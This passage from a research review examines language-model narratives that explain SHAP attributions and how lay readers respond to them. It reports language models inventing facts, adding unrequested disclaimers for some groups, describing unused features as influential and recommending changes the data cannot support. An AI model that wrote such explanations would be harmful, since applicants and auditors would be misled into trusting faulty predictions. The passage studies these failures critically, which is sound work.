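The errors affected some groups more than others because the values that led to them are more common in those groups. In the Saudi sample, 53% of women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. GPT-4o mini therefore got the sign of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. It was also right for only 34% of employees aged 21 to 30, compared with 67% of older ones. When the researchers changed only the age in the prompt, describing the young employees as older, accuracy barely moved, from 34% to 32%, so the difference came from their work experience rather than their age.

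The German comparisons between men and women are less trustworthy. In the 1994 code table, the entry for women who are divorced, separated or married also covers single men, and the entry for married or widowed men appears to cover single women. The table also reverses the code for foreign workers, which is probably why 98 of the study's 100 German borrowers count as foreign.

Claude and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups, but both showed significant differences in other respects. When the prompt included the applicant's race, 38% of Claude's narratives for non-white law school applicants included a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% of those for white applicants. Narratives with a disclaimer mentioned 11% of the features outside the top three, compared with 24% for those without. The narratives were limited to 250 words,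 and any warning about the data would also have to fit within that limit.

GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its narratives for pupils in poor health and almost never for other pupils. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the result, although the prompt stated that the random forest had not used it. An auditor who relied on such narratives could spend time looking for a fault in a column that had no effect on the prediction.

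The researchers found no significant group differences of any kind when they used one of the two most expensive models and left sex, age, race and health out of the prompt. The cheaper models still produced group differences without those details. GPT-4o mini made up more facts about women and young employees when the prompt left the details out.

### Correcting, justifying or flagging an odd sign

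A language model can do three things with an attribution that looks wrong. The "critical" credit history that lowered an applicant's risk shows the difference:

| What the language model writes | Sign | What a reader is likely to think |
|---|---|---|
| "Your critical credit history counted against you." | Wrong | This is normal |
| "Your critical credit history helped, as many approved borrowers have one." | Right | This is surprising, but there is a reason |
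| "Your file lists a critical credit history, yet this lowered your risk. That is unusual, so please check the entry." | Right | Something may be wrong |

Only the third version could lead someone to the faulty code table, but the second has the same sign accuracy and would score better on any measure that rewards short texts.

Stronger language models make the first kind of sentence much rarer, as the figures for Claude show. There is no similar evidence that they reduce the second kind. A more capable model may well be better at finding a convincing reason, and most of the prompts instruct it to give one. The accuracy scores can't show whether this happens because they don't assess the stated reason. Language models sometimes raise doubts without being asked, as Lungu and Trăușan-Matu found with film reviews before they wrote a prompt to prevent it.

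The expectations that lead a language model to change a sign could also help to find odd signs. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), which deals with financial data, includes a prompt that gives a language model only the prediction task and one feature's name, with an instruction to say whether the feature's effect will be positive, negative or neutral. A tool could use similar prompts about each applicant's values, compare the answers with the SHAP signs before writing the explanation, and report the mismatches.

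This would produce some false alarms, since surprising patterns can be real. It would also miss the bank that sold its long loans just before a recession, because people expect long loans to be risky.

### What "because" adds

A narrative can give the correct sign for every feature and still imply more than SHAP supports. "We refused your application because you asked for a long loan" could describe the model's calculation or a real cause of default, as could the story about the young renter. An applicant could also take it to mean that the bank would have approved a shorter loan.

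*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists three claims from published research that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions: that a feature caused a prediction, that one feature matters more than another for the outcome the model predicts, and that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value. The third claim fails even for a model that just adds up weighted features. If each extra month adds 0.4 points of risk and the average loan lasts 18 months, the length of a 48-month loan gets a SHAP value of 30 × 0.4 = +12 points, but making the loan a month longer adds only 0.4.

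The first claim has some justification, because a computer did calculate the refusal partly from the loan length. But a lay reader is unlikely to distinguish the factors in the calculation from the reasons people default. For example, "Because you applied on paper" accurately described the bank's calculation, even though applying on paper doesn't cause people to default.

The survey also describes work by Janzing and colleagues that gives some attributions a causal meaning if the model approximates the real averages well and the user supplies a correct map of what causes what. For the bank with two branches, that map would have to include the branch, so someone would already have to know about the confound.

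Cedro and Martens consider causes and effects essential to a good narrative. But a passage they quote in support sets a higher standard than using causal words: "the narrative must involve events that are causally relevant" to what it explains. SHAP values alone can't show that a feature meets this standard.

Turning a list into a story can also add a sequence of events that never took place. In Cedro and Martens's sample narrative for the 22-year-old, the model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount". The applicant's age then moves the assessment back towards good risk, and the housing status builds "on that shift". This reads as if the model had considered one fact at a time. But SHAP averages over every order in which the features could be added, and the narrative presents them in order of the size of their contributions.

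Causal claims have the most practical effect when they become advice, which the prompt in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study explicitly requested. In the narrative for the 48-month loan, Claude wrote that long loans increase the "perceived risk of default", which is a careful description of what the model does. Claude then recommended a loan of about 18 months, a healthier account balance and perhaps a smaller sum. The SHAP values don't show whether any of these changes would make the applicant more likely to repay, or even what the new prediction would be. Claude had no SHAP value for the loan amount, because it was not among the top three features. It had only the requested amount and the average among approved applicants.

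## How lay readers respond to written explanations

Claude's recommendation of an 18-month loan can mislead only an applicant who believes it. Most evidence on how people read written explanations of AI predictions comes from volunteers who judged decisions about strangers. These volunteers like the explanations and often understand a prediction better after reading them, but they also tend to follow the AI more, even when it is wrong.

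### What the XAIstories surveys asked

The best evidence for narratives comes from four surveys that Martens and colleagues ran on XAIstories. For one, they recruited 66 people without data-science training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person read two narratives that GPT-4 had written from SHAP values. Participants found the narratives convincing in 123 of 132 judgements (93.2%).

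This result came from a yes-or-no question about whether the story gave "a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction". Readers saw the person's details and the narrative, without any SHAP values or chart. In the published example, they were also told that the pupil had failed mathematics, as predicted, which presumably made the story easier to believe. They didn't compare the narratives with anything, although Martens and colleagues describe them as finding the narratives "more convincing", and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as a comparison with SHAP explanations alone. In the same survey, 79.7% agreed that they felt more confident in their understanding with the narratives than without them, although they had never seen a prediction without one.

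Another 36 people, all data scientists, answered a similar survey with the SHAP chart in front of them. They found the narratives convincing 77.8% of the time. Only 38.9% said the narratives made them more confident in their understanding, but 91.7% expected the narratives to have this effect on a general audience.

In a survey by Martens and colleagues, 82 people saw six photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled, such as a lighthouse labelled a missile. They wrote their own explanation of each mistake and then read one by GPT-4. For some of its explanations, GPT-4 had a counterfactual, meaning a change to the input that changes the classifier's answer. Blurring a cloud, for example, changed the answer for the lighthouse picture. People rated 75.4% of these explanations at least as convincing as their own.

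GPT-4 wrote the other explanations without a counterfactual, so it had no information about what had influenced the classifier. People still rated 66.8% of them at least as convincing as their own explanations. Most of the appeal seems to come from the story itself. People took an average of five seconds to read and judge each one.

### Did readers understand the model better?

The fourth survey tested understanding. Martens and colleagues asked 68 people to imagine working at a bank and gave them four tasks, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP chart.

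| Task | Correct with narrative | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict how changing two features would affect the model's decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Decide on the loan (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant, and the first is very large. Part of the first difference may come from the tool's design, because the prompt requires every narrative to end with a summary and participants were asked to recognise a summary. The narratives and charts also covered different applicants, and some cases may have been easier to summarise. Still, only a third of people could pick out the main reasons from a chart, so sending charts to a lender's customers would explain very little to them.

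Martens and colleagues did not test a plain list of sentences, such as "your low account balance raised the predicted risk". Such a list might have done as well against the chart as a story did, so the survey doesn't show that readers need a story.

Better understanding did not bring people's loan decisions closer to the model's. The survey did not record which applicants repaid, so we can't tell whether closer agreement would have been better. When asked about speed, 72.1% of participants preferred the narratives, but on average they took 10.6% longer to answer with a narrative than with a chart. That difference was not statistically significant, but the timings do not support their impression that they were faster with narratives.

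All four tasks concerned the model or the decision, so someone reading a narrative from the bank with the undelivered letters could get full marks without knowing that the bank had mislabelled some of its renters.

### Neutral and persuasive explanations

Marusich and colleagues tested whether written explanations help people make correct decisions. They recruited 320 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and divided them into eight groups of 40. Four groups used a table of personal details to guess whether someone in US census data earned more than a certain amount, and the other four guessed whether a pupil would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction for each case. For each task, one group got no explanation, and the other three read neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. Each person made 20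 decisions, rated their confidence in each and then learned whether they had been right.

GPT-4o made the predictions and wrote the explanations, and its predictions were right between 67% and 76% of the time. The experiment shows how explanatory text affects people who are given a prediction. It can't show how readers respond to a faithful account of SHAP values, because it used no attribution method.

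Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues registered their expectations that more persuasive text would make people rely on the AI more and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of presentation (*p* = 0.44), and the explanations did not change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Reliance, the share of cases in which people followed the AI's prediction, was highest with the neutral text, but only the difference between neutral text and no text was significant. Reliance was lower with the extreme text than with the neutral text, perhaps because people distrusted its exaggerated language.

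A further analysis, which was not part of the original plan, separated right predictions from wrong ones. With explanations, reliance on the wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on the right ones. When there are only two possible answers, a person's accuracy is

$$A=a\,r_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,(1-r_{\text{wrong}})$$

where *a* is the share of AI predictions that are right, and the two *r*'s are the shares of right and wrong predictions that the person follows. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and both *r*'s rise by 5 points. Accuracy then rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a small gain, so the result doesn't prove that the explanations had no effect on accuracy. But any gain would come from following a mostly correct AI more often, and people would be no better at spotting its mistakes.

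About 30% of people in the groups with no text or neutral text were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% in the two persuasive groups. This difference was not significant either. People in all the groups found out after each decision whether the AI had been right, an advantage that a refused applicant lacks.

### Can lay readers judge accuracy?

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts and lay people rate the same explanations. The researchers took 20 exchanges from a system that answers questions about loan and diabetes predictions. Each exchange included the system's original template-based answer and a new one written by a GPT-4 model. Nine AI experts and 11 lay people rated both answers from 1 to 5. The raters could see the prediction and the underlying explanation,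 and the researchers told them to count anything that went beyond this information as incorrect, however plausible it seemed.

| Raters | Quality | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Lay people | Factual correctness | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Experts | Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 |
| Lay people | Plausibility | 3.29 | 4.26 |

The experts rated the language model's answers as significantly less correct than the templates. Feustel and colleagues report that lay people rated them as more correct, but this difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.42), so it is safer to conclude that lay people as a group did not perceive the drop in accuracy that the experts did. Both groups found the language model's answers more plausible than the templates.

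For answers based on SHAP values, the experts' average score for correctness was 4.55 with the template and 2.35 with the language model. The researchers had reversed the direction of the bars in the SHAP chart to make it easier for lay people to read, and the language model sometimes described the bars as if they still pointed the usual way. Lay people also gave the language model's answers a lower score for correctness, 3.29 against 3.91, but again the difference was not significant. They still preferred the language model's version overall.

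The study is small, and the lay people came from the researchers' own circle. Raters also hardly agreed with one another about correctness. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, even the three most consistent experts scored only 0.02, and the three most consistent lay people scored 0.04. A company that asks a few customers whether its letters seem accurate will therefore learn little about the letters' accuracy.

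### Moles and melanomas

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on lay readers. The paper followed a detailed preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). In the experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs of marks on the skin and judged whether each mark was a melanoma or a harmless mole, both with and without an AI's answer. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

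Each person saw an image classifier's answers in one of four forms: with only a confidence figure, with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classifier, with similar photographs, or with a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, wrote the explanations. The table shows by how many percentage points people's accuracy changed when they had the classifier's answer.

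| What came with the answer | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if people were simply following the AI more often. The written explanation did best overall because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the confidence figure alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the written explanation would do worse than the confidence figure alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

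A model can be well above that figure on average but far below it for one group, such as the people who applied on paper at the bank's branch A. Figures for moles may not apply to loans, but a persuasive explanation would do the most harm in a group like this. A test on all applicants together could still show a benefit.

GPT-4V applied vague medical criteria too readily more often than it invented symptoms, which was rare. For example, it wrote of one harmless but unusual mole that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and lay readers were not deterred by those with low ratings. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people without medical training found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt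 may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious wording might be less harmful.

The researchers also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the condition in a photograph without a list of options. Wrong AI answers barely affected the physicians' accuracy. The lead researcher, Orson Xu, says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but for a less experienced reader "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

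This is plausible, but the experiment probably exaggerates the physicians' resistance. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so a wrong suggestion could rarely turn a correct answer into a wrong one. This could happen much more often with lay people, who were right about 70% of the time. It is fairer to compare the physicians with 320 medical students who saw the same photographs, and the students did rely on the AI more. But the AI also influenced the physicians. When they saw its answer and a written explanation before forming their own view, the share who never got a case right unless the AI did rose by 19 percentage points.

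### Chest X-rays with text and heat maps

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. An AI suggested a finding for each one, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation or with both. The researchers told participants that each of these four formats came from a different AI model, but the same model made all the suggestions.

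Participants liked the text best and ranked the heat map last. They estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text. Overall, none of the four versions led to significantly better decisions than the others. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw only text were 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only a heat map.

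Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much correct medical information each explanation contained. A wrong suggestion can come with a largely correct explanation, such as one that accurately describes a shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. Participants were 10.1% more likely to accept a wrong suggestion with this kind of explanation than with none. An accurate narrative about a model with a data fault also combines correct details with a wrong conclusion. The comparison is inexact because the radiologists checked the text against the X-ray, not against an attribution.

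The combination of text and heat map worked best when good explanations came with right suggestions and poor explanations came with wrong ones. In those cases it raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, while text alone brought no such improvement. A doctor who reads about fluid at the base of the lung but sees a heat map centred on the shoulder has a reason to look again, even if the heat map doesn't show exactly how the model works. An applicant who gets a refusal letter has nothing similar to compare with the text.

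### When explanations helped

In at least one experiment, experts made better decisions with written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Those who received GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. When the diagnosis was wrong, the group given step-by-step reasoning followed it about 30% of the time, roughly as often as the group given little or no explanation.

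Some of this gain may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only an answer, a difference of one case. The radiologists' advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. It disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues analyzed only the cases where every format was equally right or wrong, though that left fewer cases in which the AI could make a difference.

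The form of the text also mattered. A third group of radiologists received a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they followed it at least 63% of the time, despite having four alternatives.

Explanations for skin specialists have had mixed results. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate when they saw explanations with the AI's answer than when they saw the answer alone. The review *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (2026) describes another study in which explanations made clinicians more confident but no more accurate.

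The studies with good results differed from those with bad results in several ways. XAIstories improved people's understanding of the model, which is easier than helping them make a correct decision about a person. The lay people judging moles benefited because the AI was usually right. The radiologists had the scan and years of training, so they could reject reasoning that didn't fit it. In the chest X-ray experiment, explanations were most useful when they were worse for the cases the AI got wrong.

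The last condition is the hardest to meet when the training data are faulty. A poor description of an X-ray can alert a doctor to a poor diagnosis. But an attribution looks as orderly for a mistaken refusal as for a correct one, so readers who judge a prediction by the quality of its explanation will trust bad predictions as much as good ones.

### What readers infer beyond the text

Readers also draw conclusions that are not in the explanation, such as that they now understand the model as a whole. The loan study by Chromik and colleagues is direct evidence of this, because people's sense of understanding fell once the researchers tested it. XAIstories offers only suggestive evidence of the same thing. With a narrative, 83.8% of people could choose the right summary of one decision but only 64.7% could predict how the model would respond to a change, though the two questions may not have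 been equally hard. The doctors who thought the model with text was more accurate than the one with heat maps also judged a whole system by the style of its explanations.

Lay readers also infer that anything an explanation leaves out must be in order. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this. The researchers used AI systems that answer questions about pictures, and secretly gave the systems some of the pictures in greyscale. The 160 participants saw every picture in colour. Half saw only the systems' answers, and the other half also saw explanations. For one landscape, a system given the greyscale version answered that the season was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry".

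The explanations did not help people notice that the system lacked colour, contrary to what Sieker and colleagues had expected. People who saw explanations rated the systems as more competent, whether or not the pictures had been in colour. Readers naturally assume that a system that mentions green can detect it. One reason for caution is that each participant saw a mixture of systems and picture types, which made it harder to notice a pattern in any one of them.

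A refusal letter that compares an applicant with "approved borrowers" could encourage a similar assumption, that someone has checked those borrowers' records. In the XAIstories survey, some lay readers did complain that the narratives covered too few features and gave an incomplete picture. But a reader would need to know much more about the model to ask how the bank had decided who counted as a defaulter.

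The most harmful inference an applicant can draw from an explanation is that changing a feature would change the real outcome. To reach it, the applicant first infers how the model's prediction would change, and then that the real outcome would change too. The second task in the XAIstories test covered the first inference by asking people to predict what would happen to the model's decision if two features changed. More people gave the expected answer with a narrative than with a chart. SHAP values don't contain that answer, so these readers were guessing from the direction of each effect.

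The evidence for the second step is less direct. The narrative about the pupil who failed mathematics stated that poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics". That is a claim about the pupil's life, but the survey asked only whether the narrative explained the model's prediction. People who answered yes had no opportunity to accept the explanation but reject the claim about the pupil. In the skin experiment, lay people did use an explanation of a classifier's answer as evidence about the mole, and changed their diagnosis accordingly.

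Readers in these experiments were never asked what would make a borrower more likely to repay. Applicants who have read that a long loan counted against them could be asked whether a shorter loan would lower the bank's estimate of their risk and, separately, whether it would make them more likely to repay. If most people gave the same answer to both questions, they would be treating the bank's model as a description of their own finances.

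## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

A question about shorter loans would show how much applicants believe the bank's model, but not whether they could find a fault in it. To measure that, researchers have to know what the fault is. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu could not be sure that the film reviews they flagged had wrong labels, so nobody can say how often the explanations led them to a real mistake. The corrected code table for the German Credit data appeared 25 years after the faulty one. Until then, a reader who found the explanations sensible would have seemed to understand them.

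In a planted-fault test, researchers put a known fault into the data or inputs and see whether explanations reveal it. They first have to confirm that the model learned the fault, since a heat map can highlight a watermark that the network doesn't use. They also need a sound model for comparison. A 60% rejection rate for the faulty model is weak evidence that the explanations help if 55% of readers also reject the sound one.

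### Birds in the sky, dogs in the bamboo

Much of the method comes from two studies led by Julius Adebayo at MIT. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model's stored numbers, or the inputs it receives in use. They then created examples of each kind and applied a range of attribution methods to them, including LIME and a version of SHAP.

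To plant one fault in the training data, researchers pasted every bird onto a blue sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. To check that it had learned the backgrounds, they gave it pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them. It classified 97% of these by background, labelling sky as bird and bamboo as dog.

An ideal heat map for this network would highlight the background and leave the animal blank. The researchers scored each method's maps on their visual similarity to this ideal, where identical pictures score 1 and random noise scores almost 0. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. A second comparison was more lenient because its standard was partly the method's own map of an empty background. Every method scored at least 0.78 on it, and the two that had scored below 0.1 now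 scored 0.89 and 0.98.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that attributions can diagnose this fault, which seems fair for most of the methods. But they knew where to look, and a reader can't tell from a heat map that highlights the sky whether relying on the sky is a mistake.

The methods did much worse on wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and retrained the network, which cut its test accuracy from 94% to 88%. They then compared two heat maps of the same training picture, one from a network trained with the right label for it and one from a network trained with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a person could hardly have told from the map which label had been used.

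Explanations can also hide faults outside the training data. When the researchers replaced the upper layers of a network with random numbers, some methods still produced nearly the same maps. Maps for pictures of clothing could also look much alike whether the network was trained on clothing or on everyday photographs. A tidy explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model suits the input.

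### What the quality testers recommended

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image models. Each tester saw photographs of dogs, the breed the model predicted and a heat map from one of three attribution methods. They rated whether the model was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

For a sound model, the median rating was 4 with two of the methods and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a model trained on wrong labels, the medians were 1 or 2. Most testers said they based their ratings on the predictions, not the heat maps, so the lower ratings are weak evidence that the explanations helped. The researchers had shuffled all the labels for this part of the study, not just 10% of them, so the model was presumably naming breeds almost at random, and anyone familiar with the breeds could see that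 something was wrong.

The misleading backgrounds were a fairer test because the heat map was the main clue to the fault. Each breed had its own background in both the training and test pictures, such as a canyon for beagles and a motorway for pugs, so the predicted breeds would mostly have looked right. Most testers said the heat map failed to highlight the part of the picture they expected. Yet the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some testers still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, the faulty model's average rating was 3.05, slightly above the sound model's 2.81.

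More than 80% of the testers had some experience with machine learning. They could also check a prediction by looking at the dog, while a refused loan applicant has no similar way to check the bank's decision. Even if the bank had shuffled all its loan records, each refusal letter would still have looked ordinary.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues turned to faults that the user has no reason to suspect. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. Nobody has told her that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The researchers ask whether explanations could help her discover this.

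They worked with X-rays of knees, X-rays of children's hands and photographs of dogs. To one class in each set, such as the hands of children before puberty, they added a false signal: a visible tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a slight blur in the background. They measured a model's dependence on the signal with a spurious score:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\bigl[f(x_{+s})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\bigr]$$

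Here *f* is the model, *x* is a picture without the signal, *x* with the subscript +*s* is the same picture with the signal added, and *j* is the class that the signal went with in training. Suppose the model puts 100 untagged hand X-rays in age groups other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 90 of them to the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. These cutoffs give a clear contrast but leave out models that rely moderately on a false signal, as many real ones probably do.

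The same calculation works for a loan model. At the bank with two branches, the model that used only the type of application form predicted a 7% risk for online applicants and 23% for paper ones. With a refusal threshold of 20%, changing "online" to "paper" turns every approval into a refusal, so the score is 1. The score is 0 for the ideal model, which uses only the branch. A legitimate feature could also score highly, so the score can't show whether the dependence is a fault. The researchers point out that someone who knows the field has to decide that.

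They then used three measures to compare heat maps from spurious and normal models. The table gives the hand X-ray results as ranges across four attribution methods.

| Measure | What it compares | Better if | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | The spurious model's map of an X-ray with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
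| Cause for concern | The two models' maps of an X-ray without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | The two models' maps of an X-ray with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The attributions highlighted the tag reasonably well when the X-ray contained it, but they did not highlight the blur, which has no clear outline. In the false-alarm results, maps of tagged X-rays looked moderately alike even when one of the models ignored the tag.

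The cause-for-concern measure is closest to the engineer's problem, because she may have only ordinary X-rays to look at. A high value means that the spurious model's explanations look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods gave no warning of an unknown tag. Their figures are less clear, since three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which counts as weak similarity on their own scale. The maps did differ, but two sound models might differ as much if they started training from different random numbers. Without that comparison, a value of 0.37 is hard to interpret.

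The researchers also tested two other types of explanation. In a concept method, the user supplies pictures of a concept and the tool estimates how much a prediction depends on it. This revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, they found no significant difference between the spurious model and the normal one. The other method ranks the training pictures by their influence on a prediction. This could reveal the tag if the user happened to start with a tagged X-ray and noticed what the top-ranked pictures had in common.

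### Participants with and without a warning

The researchers then asked 200 people to assess a dog-breed model, again on a scale from 1 to 5. They told one group that the model might rely on false signals and told the other nothing. Of the 200, 52 had no familiarity with machine learning and 47 had little, so about half were close to lay users. The table shows the median recommendations.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
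|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept method | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants did not clearly reject the spurious model with any of the methods unless they were warned. Even then, they rejected it only when they had the concept method and the signal was visible.

The explanations may have had some effect, since unwarned participants gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with one. But those who saw influential training pictures were just as cautious about the normal model, so their caution had little to do with the fault. Medians on a five-point scale are also a crude measure. Warned participants who saw no explanation rated the spurious model above the normal one, probably by chance.

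Someone who receives a refusal letter is like a participant in the unwarned group. The visible tag is like a column in the bank's table, such as the paper form, which SHAP can at least list. The blur is more like a confound with no column in the table, such as an unrecorded branch or a recession.

### Is the information there but invisible?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that some explanations may reveal unknown faults after all. They first objected to the three measures. In a simple test with made-up explanations, perfect heat maps scored 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure and maps of pure noise scored 0.996, so it barely separated the best possible method from a useless one. This result must depend on the kind of noise, because Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between two pictures of random noise, but it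 does support the suspicion that the values are hard to interpret.

Their alternative replaces the human reader with a computer program. For each false signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They used heat maps or other explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the program to recognise which kind had produced them, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The Explainer Divergence Score is the share the program gets right, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

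The idea comes from information theory. If the program were as good as possible, its average error, in bits, would be

$$\ell\simeq 1-D_{JS}$$

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when faulty and sound models produce the same range of explanations and 1 when the two ranges never overlap. In practice the program was seldom good enough for the formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used its accuracy instead.

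They tested this on two collections of computer-generated shapes, to which they added a small square, a stripe or faint noise.

| Type of explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

Every score was above chance. With the three-dimensional shapes, the program could identify faulty models almost perfectly from heat maps of pictures that had no false signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in such maps that a person could use.

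Both studies can be right, because people may miss something that a trained program can detect. This may also explain their finding of so little difference between networks trained on confounded and balanced photographs, since Clark and colleagues reduced each heat map to a single ratio, whereas the program could use the entire map.

But the program had learned from 70 models with exactly the fault it was looking for, so the fault was less "unknown" than the paper's title suggests. To copy this method, a bank would have to know about the fault already and train dozens of models with it and dozens without it. The program may also have picked up side effects of training on altered pictures, rather than signs that a model relied on the signal. Even a perfect score would be little help to an applicant who can't see the signs the program detects.

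Some later work searches the training data instead of starting from explanations, so nobody has to notice an odd prediction first. In *UNMASK* (2026), which covers text classifiers, a language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns that the task shouldn't require, each with a true-or-false rule that a computer can apply to any text.

### Narratives about electricity forecasts

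None of the experiments by Adebayo or Cardozo and their colleagues used narratives. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did, but unlike those experiments, it took all 2,730 judgements from language models rather than people and planted the fault in the inputs to the forecasts rather than in the training data.

Their model forecasts the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris. The researchers trained it on 140 weeks of data and tested it on the next 60. Its nine features are consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each turned the SHAP values for every forecast into a narrative of up to six bullet points and 200 words. In an earlier study by the same group, such narratives scored above 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

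The same two language models then acted as readers. Their prompt described them as having only a limited background in machine learning and statistics. They always received the forecast and the features, and in the comparisons below they also received the SHAP values, so the researchers could test what a narrative added to the numbers. On the first four tasks, the narrative did not significantly improve accuracy.

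| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would react to changes in three features | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |

These results are weaker evidence against narratives than they seem. Three of the four differences slightly favour the narratives, and the experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the first task, the apparent loss comes from answers that the researchers' program couldn't read and mostly counted as wrong. Without those answers, both figures are about 47%.

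Estimating the error was also close to impossible, because the narratives were based on SHAP values, which don't show whether a prediction is right. The judges had to choose between four ranges of error, and the forecast was off by 5% to 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks. A judge that always chose this range would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the language models were in either version of the task. The third task was the only one in which the judges did better than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

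### The placebo narratives

The second experiment also included placebo narratives to separate the effect of a narrative's content from the effect of having any text at all. Each judge saw the forecast and SHAP values for one week, together with a fluent narrative written about another week.

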